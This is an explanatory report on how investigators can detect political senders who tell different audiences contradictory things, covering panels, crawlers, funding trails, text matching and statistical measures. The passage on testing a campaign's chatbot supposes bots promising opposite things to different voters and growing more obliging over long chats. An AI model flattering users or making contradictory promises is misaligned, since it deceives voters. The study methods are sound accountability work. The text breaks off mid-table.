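Panelists can instead report the ads they notice. *The persuasiveness of political targeting* (Chu, 2025) describes a companion study in which voters used their phones to record the political ads they saw each day on any device or channel. The ads didn't necessarily match the issues voters cared about, and Chu concluded that Dutch targeting was less sophisticated than theorists had supposed. This method covers far more than Facebook on a desktop computer, but it misses ads that people scroll past or forget.

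### How many people a panel needs

Suppose a message reaches 1% of voters and a researcher has a panel of 300 voters picked at random. Each panelist has a 99% chance of not receiving it, so the chance that all 300 miss it is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The panel therefore has about a 95% chance of including at least one recipient. If the message reaches 1 voter in 10,000, that chance falls to about 3%.

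Finding a contradiction takes a recipient of each message. The table assumes that the two messages go to separate segments of equal size.

| Share of voters each message reaches | Chance that 300 people include a recipient of one given message | Chance that they include recipients of both | Panel needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 90% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 7% | 3,000 |
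| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | Under 0.1% | 30,000 |

A panel of 30,000 would be almost twice the size of Ad Observer's user base in 2021. Small panels are good at detecting broad campaigns but nearly useless against narrow ones, which AI has made cheap to run.

These figures are also optimistic, because no real panel is a random sample. Suppose the message that reaches 1% of the population goes only to Hispanic people, and so reaches about 6% of them. A random sample of 300 people would include about 49 Hispanic panelists, but a panel of that size with Citizen Browser's mix would have about 17. The chance of catching the message would fall from 95% to about 65%. Weighting, the usual remedy in polling, can make those 17 people count for more in an average, but it can't recover a message that none of them received.

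A researcher who can guess which group a message targets needs far fewer volunteers. A message that goes to 1 voter in 10,000 across a state may go to 1 in 10 in a particular neighbourhood, and 30 volunteers from there would have a 96% chance of including a recipient. Two panels of 30, in Dearborn and a Jewish neighbourhood near Pittsburgh, could well have picked up both sides of the Future Coalition campaign. It is hard to know where to recruit, especially if a sponsor uses an uploaded list of people who have nothing visible in common.

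### Crawling websites from different cities

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically and saves what it finds. It needs no volunteers, and it can collect the ads that websites show to visitors in another city by routing its traffic through that city. In *Exploring Political Ads on News and Media Websites*, Yoshikawa and Roesner (2025) used a crawler to visit 745 news and media sites from Seattle, Los Angeles and Atlanta in the weeks around the 2024 US election.

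The crawler started each visit with a clean browser profile, so advertisers had no browsing history to use. It located ads with a list that ad-blocking software uses and took a screenshot of each. Other software extracted the words from the screenshots and grouped ads on similar subjects. One of the researchers then read and classified those that looked political. The researchers identified 315 political ads out of 15,110, about 2%. The software had missed 80 of these, which the researchers found while exploring the data. They didn't check the whole collection by hand, so they probably missed others.

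In Atlanta, 56% of the political ads gave information about voting, and a quarter were about voter eligibility, with warnings such as "Voting without citizenship is a crime". The crawler found no ads of either kind in Seattle, where 14% of the political ads were about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Atlanta had no ads about the conflict.

The difference between Seattle and Atlanta could be a difference between early October and election week, because the crawler ran in Seattle from 4 to 11 October and in Atlanta from 31 October to 7 November. It also ran from a university server in Seattle but through household internet connections in Atlanta. For Los Angeles, the researchers used a data centre belonging to Bright Data, an Israeli company, and got many ads in Hebrew, perhaps because advertisers had learned to associate those connections with Hebrew speakers. They left Los Angeles out of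 most of their analysis. Crawling cities on the same days and through the same kind of connection would make comparisons between them more reliable.

A crawl also records where each ad appeared, which can reveal its real audience. Many of the warnings to non-citizens appeared on PJ Media and similar right-wing sites. Yoshikawa and Roesner suspect that the advertisers were really trying to make conservative voters worry about fraud. A reader who had only the text would have thought the ads were meant for non-citizens.

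The sample was too small to compare what one sponsor said in two places. The crawler recorded 52 Republican Party ads in Atlanta and none in Seattle. Because its profile was clean, it could receive only ads targeted by place or website, not ads aimed at donor lists or at people who seemed interested in Gaza.

### Emails, texts and paper mail

Campaigns will email almost anyone who signs up. For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues built software to join mailing lists automatically and a server to store the emails. During the 2020 election cycle, they collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations. They found that most senders used manipulative tactics, some of them deceptive, to get people to open their emails.

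An archive like this works well for comparing senders. To compare what one sender tells different people, researchers would have to sign up under several invented identities, such as a retired farmer and a student in different towns, and see whether the emails differ. They would still see only what a campaign sends to people who joined its list. A campaign that buys addresses or matches them to voting records would know that the identities were invented.

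Text messages are harder to collect because people rarely sign up for them. Phone companies don't share any database of political texts (Putterman, 2024), so what the public knows about them usually comes from recipients. Progress 2028, the fake left-wing platform, ran Facebook ads and sent texts in 2024. The ads named Progress 2028 as the payer, but the texts had no disclaimer. Reporters knew what was in them because a Republican voter in Pennsylvania gave some to 404 Media.

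The Harris platform presumably didn't appeal to him much, and his case suggests a bias in any collection that relies on complaints. People forward messages that strike them as odd or offensive. A voter who gets a promise she likes has no reason to tell a reporter, so tips will tend to come from people the sender reached by mistake. Volunteers could avoid this bias by handing over every political text they receive, whatever they think of it.

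Cheek (2025) published such a collection for a single phone, with 580 texts that Democratic-aligned groups, including the Biden and Harris campaigns, sent to one person between December 2023 and November 2024, or about 12 a week. It's a good record of what one voter received, but it includes no other voters' texts for comparison. Texts from a few dozen phones belonging to voters of different ages, places and parties would be far more useful.

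Paper mail has to come from recipients too. A photograph preserves a flyer's wording, but to tell which segment received it, a researcher also needs the date, the recipient's neighbourhood and preferably their party registration. Even well-known sponsors are hard to cover completely. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) is a watchdog's online library of ads from ten political groups funded by the tech industry. The project says it can't catalogue all of the groups' digital ads and asks the public to send in any it has missed.

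### One question from a hundred identities

One copy of a text or flyer usually shows what the sender told many people, but a copy of one chatbot conversation shows only what the bot told one person. Instead of collecting conversations, a tester can use persona testing: asking a chatbot the same question many times, posing as a different person each time, and comparing the answers.

*Consistency AI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) applied this to general-purpose language models. The researchers drew 100 personas from a public set of invented people that the chip company NVIDIA had modelled on US census data. Each persona included sex, age, marital status, education, occupation and other background details. The researchers added the persona's description to a question, such as whether the US-Mexico border is secure, and sent both to the model. The current version of the study covers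 15 topics and 25 models, which makes 37,500 queries. The project was cheap, with $700 in credits covering a good part of it.

To compare the answers, they used software that turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each list can be treated as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A hundred answers make 4,950 pairs, and a model's score on a topic is the average cosine over those pairs.

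In the first version of the study, 19 models scored between 0.7896 and 0.9065, with a mean of 0.8656. In the current version, run in November 2025, scores ranged from 0.6719 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.9137 for xAI's Grok-4, with a mean of 0.8555. Answers varied least between personas on the US trade deficit and most on housing costs. Developers have since released newer models, so the ranking matters less now than the method.

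Models vary their answers even to the same person, so a score below 1 doesn't show that a model treats people differently. As a control, Banyas and colleagues asked every model one question, about genetically modified food, 100 times as the same persona. Twenty of the 25 models gave less similar answers across personas than to that one persona, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But when the researchers compared which people, organisations and places the answers named, only 14 of the 25 varied more across personas, about what chance would produce. The control is also limited because it covers only one question and one persona.

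The reported differences are mostly of emphasis. When asked about the border, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max began some answers with the work of the border agency and others with the border's length. The personas who got the first kind averaged 39 years old, and those who got the second averaged 21. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave personas under 21 a simpler answer that compared border documents to a library card. None of this is contradictory, and simplifying for children seems reasonable.

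The scores also don't measure contradiction. The lowest score for any model on any topic, 0.4880 for a Mistral model on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, came partly from blank or invalid answers. A model could also score well while telling two people opposite things. "She will stop the runway" and "she will build the runway" share most of their words and their subject, so an embedding could easily rate them as close.

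### Testing a candidate's bot

If the invented candidate who promised some voters a runway and promised others to stop it has a texting bot, a tester could ask it "What will she do about the runway?" once as a resident under the flight path and once as a hotel owner downtown. Opposite promises to the two would be a contradiction, but the bot might also give different answers to two hotel owners. To show that the identity made the difference, the tester has to repeat each conversation, perhaps ten times, using personas that differ in only one detail.

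Testers have to ask about commitments as well as facts, and some of the conversations should be long. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that some people talk to his firm's agent "for hours". A bot that answers the first question carefully might be much more obliging by the fortieth message. Banyas and colleagues, who asked each question only once per persona, expect models to drift further towards a user's views in longer exchanges.

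A candidate's bot is also harder to reach than a commercial chatbot. It contacts phone numbers that the campaign has chosen, and the campaign may know each owner's age, address and party registration. A new number with an invented identity has no such records, so the bot might treat every persona as an unknown voter. The best testers would be real voters with different records who agree to send the same questions within the same few hours, before anyone has time to change the bot's instructions.

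The test's size is another problem. Asking five questions under 20 identities, ten times each, takes 1,000 conversations. The Wisconsin bot had just over 10,000 in total, so the operator would probably notice the test and could make the bot behave better until it was over. The test would also add 1,000 invented opinions to the campaign's information about what voters want. A tester who already suspects a particular promise could check it with 20 conversations, which would be easy to hide and do little harm.

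Even a perfect test shows only what a bot says to testers. Conversation logs would show what the bot had told voters, if the company running it kept them and let somebody examine them. They would include questions no tester thought to ask and promises too rare to turn up in 20 conversations. If they also included the bot's instructions and the information it held about each voter, an examiner could see whether the campaign had set the bot up to tell voters different things. Logs would improve the tests too. Banyas and colleagues suggest using real chat logs as prompts, and a tester could ask the bot a real voter's question again under other identities.

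The main objection is privacy, because people tell these bots about their debts, illnesses and immigration cases. Having software remove identifying details before anybody reads the data, as Citizen Browser did, would help, though a personal story is harder to disguise than a name. To compare what different audiences were told, an examiner would also have to keep the party, age or neighbourhood attached to each conversation.

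Without the company's cooperation, the only other copies are on voters' phones. Volunteers could donate them, but very few would have any. If a campaign texted everyone on a panel of 300 volunteers and they replied at the rate Wisconsin voters did, researchers would get about three conversations.

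## How are separate senders traced to one source?

Contradictory messages are evidence against a sender only if the same sender is behind both. If one voter hears that Trump's movement is a menace and another hears that it is the country's salvation, the messages usually come from two groups that disagree. Future Coalition was easy to connect to both of its scripts because it paid for them under one name. A more careful donor would use separate committees, which investigators would then have to connect through election filings, company registers, or features shared by the senders' pages, ads and accounts.

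### From one ad to its opposite

Anyone can retrace the links that Koltai published on 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, because they are based on public records. The Utah ad that praised a Democrat for fighting MAGA supported Ben McAdams, and Google's Ads Transparency Center lists its sponsor as Think Big. Searching for the sponsor's other ads doesn't help, because Think Big backs only Democrats.

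But Think Big is a super PAC, so it must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), and its reports list Leading the Future as its main funder. Leading the Future is also a super PAC and must report its spending. It had paid out about $52 million, most of it to Think Big and to American Mission, a committee that backs only Republicans. Searching Google's archive for American Mission brings up the Texas ad for Chris Gober, a "MAGA warrior".

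A reporter who traces the McAdams ad to its donor learns who paid for it, but has to check the donor's other committees to find that the same donor also paid for an ad with the opposite message.

Public First Action, the rival network, is built in much the same way. The figures in this table are from just before the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI | Against rules that it thinks constrain innovation | For safety rules |
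| Legal form | Super PAC | Non-profit |
| Known funding | $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders | $40 million from Anthropic |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big, $20 million | Jobs and Democracy, $15.4 million |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission, $20 million | Defending Our Values, $7.9 million |
| Democrat in the example ad | Ben McAdams, Utah | Colin Allred, Texas |
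| Republican in the example ad | Chris Gober, Texas | Carlos De La Cruz, Texas |

Both networks ran ads that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the voters they targeted. Public First Action's two example ads don't mention AI.

Money is harder to trace starting from Public First Action, because a non-profit of its type doesn't have to disclose its donors or its payments. An investigator has to look for super PACs that reported receiving money from it. Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values and a bipartisan committee called Public First PAC all did. Public First PAC received $1 million from Public First Action but paid out $4.4 million, so it must have had other donors. It gave $4 million of that to Jobs and Democracy and $300,000 to Defending Our Values. Anthropic's donation to Public First Action is public because the company announced it.

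Koltai's evidence concerns who paid for the ads, not who or what wrote them. ArcaMax (2026), which put the two networks' spending at more than $37 million by June, quotes an ad for an Oregon congresswoman: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down". The reporter joked that the text was so generic it almost seemed machine-written. Campaigns were writing lines like that long before language models existed, so bland copy is no evidence that a model wrote it. Authorship would also matter little for tracing, since the filings would lead to the same donors whoever wrote the script.

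### Where the filings stop

The funding trail ends at the first group that doesn't have to report. Leading the Future has its own non-profit, Build American AI, which is reportedly spending large undisclosed sums to promote the American AI industry, according to *Complaint* (2026), filed by the campaign finance watchdog Campaign Legal Center. The trail from Future Coalition also ended at a non-profit, Building America's Future.

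Filings can also come too late, because a super PAC formed in the last weeks of a campaign may not have to name its donors until after the vote. In an opinion piece about a super PAC and a shell company whose backers stayed hidden until after an election, Mohapatra (2026) argues that the backers were betting that a fine would be a low price for anonymity.

The payments committees make can reveal a connection between them, as can the donations they receive. If two committees that seem to be opponents pay the same small firm to write their ads, the same people may be behind them. Super PACs therefore have to report whom they pay. The Campaign Legal Center alleges that Think Big and American Mission got around this rule by sending nearly all of their money through two shell companies.

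By late April 2026, Think Big had paid about $6.5 million, 96.8% of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, 94.4% of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Lantern and Summit Ridge were both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025. Each gave a rented mailbox in Nevada as its address, and neither had a website. Summit Ridge's only other known client was American Mission's Florida offshoot, and Lantern had no other known clients. Yet within months of its creation, Lantern was recorded as having supplied polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting.

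Since 1983 the FEC has let a committee report a payment to its media firm without listing everyone the firm then pays. This exception is meant for independent firms that negotiate their own terms and have, or at least expect, other clients. It doesn't cover a firm that merely passes money on. In 1996 a Senate candidate, Woody Jenkins, paid a phone-bank company through his advertising agency to keep the company's name off his reports. The company had links to David Duke, a well-known white supremacist. The FEC treated the concealment as a knowing violation.

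The complaint's evidence is circumstantial. The Campaign Legal Center doesn't know who did the work, and a consultant could have an innocent reason to set up a new company for one client. But two such companies set up on the same day, for two committees with the same funder, look more planned than coincidental. The FEC may still not act. It dismissed an earlier complaint about payments to sub-vendors after three commissioners concluded that a committee must name the final recipient only if the firm in the middle is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center argues that these two companies are mere conduits.

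The alleged scheme didn't hide the network in this case, because Leading the Future reported its transfers to both super PACs. Such a scheme would matter far more if two committees had separate anonymous donors, since the name of a shared ad maker might then be the only public link between them.

### Posing as the other side

Progress 2028 posed as a left-wing platform for a Harris presidency, hiding both who funded it and which side it was on. Its Facebook page appeared on 27 September 2024. Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship counted 646 of its ads that mentioned a presidential candidate. They cost an estimated $803,427 and were seen about 61 million times. In one ad, the group said it was "beyond thrilled to have Kamala on our side" in banning fracking. In others, it thanked her for positions on guns and immigration that she had dropped or never held.

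The ads named their payer accurately, but the name gave readers no useful information. Robert Weissman of the watchdog group Public Citizen said the disclosure made the deception worse because the name sounded like a pro-Harris organisation. Putterman reports that Meta decided the ads didn't break its rules on inauthentic behaviour and left them up.

Virginia lets a corporation trade under a name other than its legal one if it registers the alternative as a "fictitious name". OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, obtained state records showing that Building America's Future had registered the name Progress 2028 in late September. Massoglia's *Pro-Trump dark money network tied to Elon Musk behind fake pro-Harris campaign* made the connection public on 16 October, less than three weeks after the page appeared. The website appeared to be the work of IMGE, a Washington firm run by Republican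 operatives, two of whom were also leaders of Building America's Future.

Once Progress 2028 is traced to Building America's Future, its messages can be compared with those of the group's other projects. Building America's Future also funded Duty to America PAC, which spent an estimated $767,472 on Facebook and Instagram ads that mentioned a presidential candidate and were shown mostly to men, especially young men. These ads complained that Harris had broken her promises on jobs, health care and tuition, and one compared her unfavourably with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. So the same group was paying to tell some voters that Harris had abandoned the left and others that she was well to the left of where she really stood. The two messages don't necessarily contradict each other, since a politician can move right on health care and left on guns, but there would have been little reason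 to compare them without knowing who had paid for both.

The tactic returned in 2026. Popular Information's *The money behind a network of sham “progressive” super PACs* reports that Lead Left PAC, Real Change PAC and California Blue PAC, which claimed to oppose Trump, spent millions in Democratic primaries. New FEC filings showed that all of their money came from Conservative Americans PAC. That committee had received everything it raised in the election cycle, over $30 million, from the American Prosperity Alliance, a Republican non-profit. The filings showed which political side the money came from but did not trace it beyond the non-profit.

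Democrats have their own obscure groups. *Where A Secretive Dem Dark Money Network May Strike Next*, Le Mahieu's report for the conservative Daily Wire, describes newly formed groups with local names that spend heavily against Republicans. One, Affordable Maine, paid for a $2.5 million television ad attacking Senator Susan Collins. A local name hides where the money comes from, but an ad attacking a Republican still makes clear which side is behind it.

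### Shared phone numbers and shared wording

When the money is hidden, investigators can look for details that a sender forgot to change. Political advertisers on Facebook supply a phone number, an email address, a postal address and a website, and the Syracuse researchers used software to connect pages that shared any of these. Between September 2023 and election day in 2024, they found 329 networks among pages whose ads mentioned a presidential candidate. They linked Future Coalition's page, which later disappeared, to a new page called FC PAC that had the same email address, website and phone number.

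Shared details such as phone numbers can link people who have only a supplier in common. In *Inauthentic Influencers* (2024), an earlier report from Syracuse University's IDJC, a shared phone number connects the pages of Adam Schiff, then a California congressman, to a political committee led by Gretchen Whitmer, the governor of Michigan. The researchers attribute the link to a shared vendor or consultant. Large firms serve dozens of campaigns, so sharing one is much weaker evidence of a common source.

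Matching contact details can also miss a network that takes basic precautions. The final Syracuse report examined seven groups and projects that Elon Musk had reportedly helped to fund, and only two, FC PAC and Duty to America, shared a contact detail. The researchers concluded that exposing such groups requires tracing their money, and that spending reports lag behind the campaign.

Similar wording can connect pages that share no contact details. *Inauthentic Influencers* describes two clusters of pages that offered Trump supporters "free" flags and coins to get their credit card numbers. The clusters had no phone number, email or website in common, but some of their ads were nearly identical. The larger cluster, which had spent about $1.5 million, also ran ads for dubious health benefits from pages that tended to sound progressive. Although the operators were running scams rather than political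 campaigns, they adapted their language to each side.

In *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, Kubinec and Mahajan (2025) searched for shared wording on a much larger scale to find out whether fossil fuel companies were spreading misleading climate messages through groups that looked independent. They started with more than 10 million political and social-issue ads on Meta's platforms and kept about 1.2 million related to climate. They scored each ad for greenwashing by combining the judgments of several language models with keywords and a list of pages that human coders had tied to the industry.

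The researchers then treated two pages as linked if the pages had run at least five high-scoring ads with very similar text (a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more). This test linked 31 pages with known fossil fuel ties to 352 others that the researchers had not identified beforehand.

Kubinec and Mahajan warn that a link doesn't prove a relationship or hidden funding. Many of the 352 pages, such as that of ExxonMobil's Mexican subsidiary, were open about their connection. Others probably had no connection. One of the pages linked to BP belongs to BOLD PAC, which works to elect Hispanic Democrats to Congress, and I doubt BP is behind it. Companies that sell gas in different countries will also praise it in similar words without consulting each other. The scores are noisy too. The ad with the highest greenwashing score was a German one that attacked Qatar over human rights.

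The method did turn up one good lead, the Empowerment Alliance, which was on none of the researchers' lists. On its Facebook page, which has 24,000 followers, the group promises to keep energy "affordable, reliable, and clean". Its ads closely resembled those of other pages with high greenwashing scores. The Energy & Policy Institute, a watchdog, had already found that the non-profit behind the page was aligned with the gas industry and that its president used to lobby for Chesapeake Energy. The similar wording was only a reason to look into the page, and the proof of its industry ties came from ordinary investigation.

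Text matching is especially poor at finding contradictory campaigns because it links senders whose messages share wording. It might have caught Future Coalition, whose scripts made the same argument with the sides swapped, but it would not connect the McAdams ad to the Gober ad. Language models also make it easy to reword a message completely for each page, so text matching will probably become less useful.

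### Accounts with no name behind them

Covert accounts don't disclose their sponsors, so investigators rely on similarities in what the accounts post and when. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) identifies more than two dozen channels as one network. The channels used synthetic presenters, invented headlines and scripts written by language models. In January 2026, one of them falsely reported that a Russian attack had destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine.

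Showing that an account is fake is easier than showing who runs it. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) describes an AI-generated woman who had more than 51,000 TikTok followers and was reposted by Trump. She had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts, on 15 January, and an American one the next day. The change is a strong sign that she was synthetic, but it doesn't show who made her or whether the same person made the other avatars.

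Accounts that repeatedly post within seconds of each other may share an operator, and so may pages that open just after similar ones close, a pattern seen in the Syracuse data. But supporters also react to the same news at the same moment, and many people schedule posts for the top of the hour.

In a large search, even a small error rate can produce more false matches than real ones. Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing an election and one operator runs 20 of them. There are about 50 million pairs of accounts, and the operator runs both accounts in 190 of them. If the timing test wrongly matches one unrelated pair in 100,000, it produces about 500 false matches. Even if it catches all 190 real pairs, only about 28% of its matches are right.

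A second clue, such as near-identical profile text, might wrongly match one unrelated pair in 1,000. If its errors were independent of the first clue's, adding it would cut the 500 false matches to about one every two searches. In practice the errors are correlated, because members of the same fan group copy each other's slogans and post at the same time. A careful investigator would want a different kind of clue, such as a payment or a shared login, before accusing anyone.

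### Deception or coalition politics?

Two ads can share a funder without the funder having deceived anybody. Interest groups often support candidates in both parties, and the parties themselves vary their message, praising one candidate for independence in a marginal district and another for loyalty in a safe one. The Intercept (2026) reports that the crypto industry has also divided its political operation into Republican and Democratic affiliates. Someone who cares only about AI policy has good reason to want allies in both parties.

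The AI networks are also fairly open about their aims to anyone who looks them up. American Mission says on its website that it backs Republicans with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision", and Think Big says nearly the same about Democrats on its own site.

The case against the networks is that few viewers will look into the sponsor, and an ad that praises a candidate for fighting MAGA implies that its sponsor cares about fighting MAGA. Koltai points to polls showing that people in both parties distrust AI, which gives both networks a motive to talk about something else. This is concealment, but it is mild because it misleads people about why the sponsor likes the candidate, and not necessarily about the candidate.

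Think Big's campaign against Alex Bores is harder to defend. Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the state's AI law, was running for Congress. According to *The Influence Machine*, a newsletter article, Think Big spent more than $4.4 million targeting him, and its ads told Democratic voters he was "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked for the data company Palantir. American Mission, a group in the same network, had taken $250,000 from a company that appears to belong to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

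Progress 2028 and the sham progressive super PACs went further by lying about which side was speaking. Some Democratic-aligned groups came close to this in 2022 by running ads in Republican primaries that boosted the candidates they thought easiest to beat. Putterman notes that those ads, unlike Progress 2028's, generally described the candidates' views accurately.

A useful test for contradiction is whether the claims concern the same person or policy. A donor who supports McAdams in Utah and Gober in Texas is practicing coalition politics without stating the motive. Telling some Utah voters that McAdams would fight Trump and others that he would work with him would be a contradiction, no matter how many committees separated the donor from the ads.

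## How can messages be compared across audiences?

An investigator who has collected a sender's messages, and knows roughly who received each one, can compare them in six steps. She breaks the messages into single claims, groups the claims by topic, picks out pairs within each topic that went to different audiences, judges whether the two claims in each pair conflict, ranks the conflicts, and asks people to check the highest-ranked ones. This procedure is meant for cases where a sender has hundreds of messages and software has to do most of the reading. A reporter with only two scripts, as in the Future Coalition case, can read both.

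Researchers have tested most of these steps, but usually one at a time and often on other kinds of text. Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on a political campaign.

| Step | What researchers have tested | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Wikipedia articles, workplace rules | Tests on ads, especially spoken words |
| Group by topic | Political ads | Reliable labels for single ads |
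| Keep pairs with different audiences | Measures of how parties' audiences differ | Any use of them to select pairs |
| Classify each pair | Short political statements, privacy policies, workplace rules | Tests on real campaigns, where conflicts are rare |
| Rank | Wikipedia facts | A ranking that takes account of audiences |
| Human review | Wikipedia facts, workplace rules | Tests with reporters or election officials |

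The closest thing to a complete test used workplace rules. Organisations revise their policies piecemeal, so a new rule can contradict a forgotten one. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to find such contradictions. On three collections of documents, the system scored between 0.840 and 0.921, where 1 means finding every contradiction with no false alarms. The researchers had written the contradictions in two of the collections, but the system also found five that were already in published rules, three in a university's regulations and two in a federal personnel manual.

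### Turning messages into claims

A claim here is a single statement or promise that makes sense by itself. "She'll stop it" is unclear out of context, so the investigator needs to record that the candidate will stop the new runway, along with who said so, when, and to whom.

Language models can compare messages across audiences, but even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, looked for facts in Wikipedia that contradict each other. They used GPT-4o to split 10,000 passages into 89,300 short facts, and software then picked out 1,880 that might contradict something elsewhere. When people checked those against the original passages, they kept only 955, because the rest didn't faithfully reflect the text. The error rate across all 89,300 facts was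 probably much lower. But a garbled fact is more likely than an accurate one to contradict something, so a search for contradictions also picks up extraction errors. Investigators should therefore check the original ads before accusing a campaign.

Claims also lose their context when software extracts them from a document. "The supervisor shall approve all requests" could be a rule about leave, overtime or purchases. Sami and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence note for every clause, explaining what it does and whom it applies to. With the notes, their search step found 98% of the contradictions, compared with 74% without them. For an ad, the note would name the candidate, the policy and the place.

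The note should also record whom a promise is about, since they may not be the people who received it. Sami and colleagues count two rules as contradictory only if both apply to some situation and nobody could obey both at once. By that test, a leave policy for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff don't contradict each other, since no employee is subject to both. Likewise, a candidate can promise to keep a fuel subsidy for farmers and end one for airlines without contradicting herself. But she does contradict herself if she tells farmers she will keep their subsidy and tells airlines she will end the farmers' subsidy.

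### Finding the pairs worth comparing

Grouping claims by topic saves work because a claim about a runway is unlikely to contradict one about school meals. Automated grouping of political ads has had mixed results. Capozzi had GPT-4o give each Swiss election ad up to three keywords, then used software to merge the 739 different keywords into 25 topics. In a sample of 100 ads, human judgement agreed with the keywords 96% of the time. Brady and Islam used a much smaller model to draw up a list of topics for American ads. They then trained software to assign those topics to individual ads, and the most accurate version agreed with human labels on 60% of a sample of 200.

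A search that only compares claims within the same topic needs the right topic label on both claims in a pair. If labels are 60% accurate and their errors are independent, both are right only 36% of the time. The search would then miss nearly two thirds of the contradictions, apart from a few whose claims landed in the same wrong topic. At 96% accuracy, it would miss about 8%.

Removing near-duplicates is also risky. Brady and Islam dropped any ad whose text was almost the same as another's, measured by a cosine similarity above 0.95. That is sensible for counting topics, but opposite promises in similar words can score that high too, so the software could discard one side of a contradiction. Someone looking for contradictions should merge only ads with identical wording.

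Sami and colleagues compared each clause with the 25 others closest to it in meaning, without using topic labels. This reduced about 1.5 million possible pairs to about 31,000. For each clause, a language model also wrote a contradicting clause, and the system gave priority to real clauses that resembled it. This method would suit campaigns well. Given "She'll stop the runway", the model might write "She'll get the runway built", and the system would look for ads like that. A reporter could do the same by hand for a few important promises.

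### How different were the two audiences?

Total variation distance is a simple measure of how much two ads' audiences differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the ads' audience shares in each category, such as a state. Suppose one ad had 80% of its audience in Michigan and 20% in Pennsylvania, and another had 5% in Michigan and 95% in Pennsylvania. The shares differ by 0.75 in each state, so the distance is half of 1.5, or 0.75. Three quarters of the first ad's audience would have to move from Michigan to Pennsylvania for the two audiences to match. A distance of 0 means that the shares are the same, and 1 means that the ads had no category in common.

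If an investigator keeps only pairs of ads with a distance above 0.5, the result depends on which categories the archive publishes, such as state or age. Forward Valley's two runway ads both went only to Michigan, so their distance by state is 0, but their distance by age might be 0.6. It is safer to calculate the distance for every available category and use the largest. A distance of 0 means that the two audiences had the same mix in that category, not that the same people saw both ads.

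Small audiences make the measure unreliable. If two ads each reach 100 people drawn from the same evenly divided population, their shares will often differ by 7 points, and sometimes by 14, by chance. A large distance may also result from the platform's algorithm rather than the sponsor's choices.

Total variation distance also ignores the order of categories. An ad that reached only people aged 25 to 34 would be at distance 1 both from an ad that reached only people aged 35 to 44 and from one that reached only people over 65. For ages, Capozzi used the Wasserstein distance, which measures, in years, how far one distribution would have to shift to match the other. It would put the first two ads about 10 years apart and the first and third more than 30 years apart. States have no natural order, so total variation distance suits them better.

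### Does the message depend on the audience?

One pair of contradictory messages could be a junior staff member's mistake, but it's harder to dismiss the contradictions as a mistake when a sponsor's message changes with its audience across many ads. Mutual information measures how much knowing the audience helps predict the message.

Suppose Forward Valley ran 100 different ads, half near the airport and half downtown.

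| Audience | "She'll stop the runway" | "She'll get it built" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the airport | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Downtown | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If the message were unrelated to the audience, each of the four cells would hold about 25 ads, a share of 0.25. Mutual information is the sum, over all the cells, of the actual share times log₂(actual share/expected share). The two large cells contribute 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.54, and the two small ones 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or −0.26, for a total of 0.28 bits. A bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The total would be 0 if the audience made no difference to the message and 1 if it always determined the message.

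With few ads, chance can produce a high figure. Suppose Forward Valley had run only ten ads, five to each audience, with five making each promise. If the promises split four to one in opposite directions, the figure would still be 0.28 bits, but assigning the ads to audiences at random would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in five. With 100 ads, it would practically never do so. An investigator can check any table by shuffling the audience labels a thousand times and counting how often the shuffled figure is at least as high as the real one.

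Mutual information is poor at finding rare contradictions. If 99 of the 100 ads promised to stop the runway and a single downtown ad promised to build it, mutual information would be about 0.01 bits, which is close to zero. That one ad could still deceive everyone who saw it, so it is still necessary to search for individual contradictory pairs.

Brady and Islam used a related measure to find which topics were unusually common in the ads each group saw. In Florida, for example, younger people saw a disproportionate share of ads about affordable housing. Brady and Islam pooled all advertisers and measured topics rather than positions. To test one sponsor for contradiction, an investigator would need to identify each ad's position on a single question. Capozzi did this by asking GPT-4o whether Swiss ads favoured Yes or No in a referendum.

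### When do two claims conflict?

*Misleading through Inconsistency* (Sagimbayeva, Bahçeci and Weber, 2025) presents what the researchers believe is the first test of whether software can recognise political inconsistency, a set of 698 pairs of short statements. Most of the material comes from Wahl-O-Mat and Smartvote, websites that help German and Swiss voters compare parties or candidates with their own views. To make a plain contradiction, the researchers paired a policy statement with a comment by a party that opposed it. They also wrote some pairs themselves and had language models draft about 80. Annotators had to assume that the same politician had made both statements on the same day.

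The annotators chose one of five labels for each pair, three of them for different types of inconsistency.

| Label | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface contradiction | Both can't be true, and the wording alone shows it | Supporting the yellow party, and never wanting to work with it | 183 |
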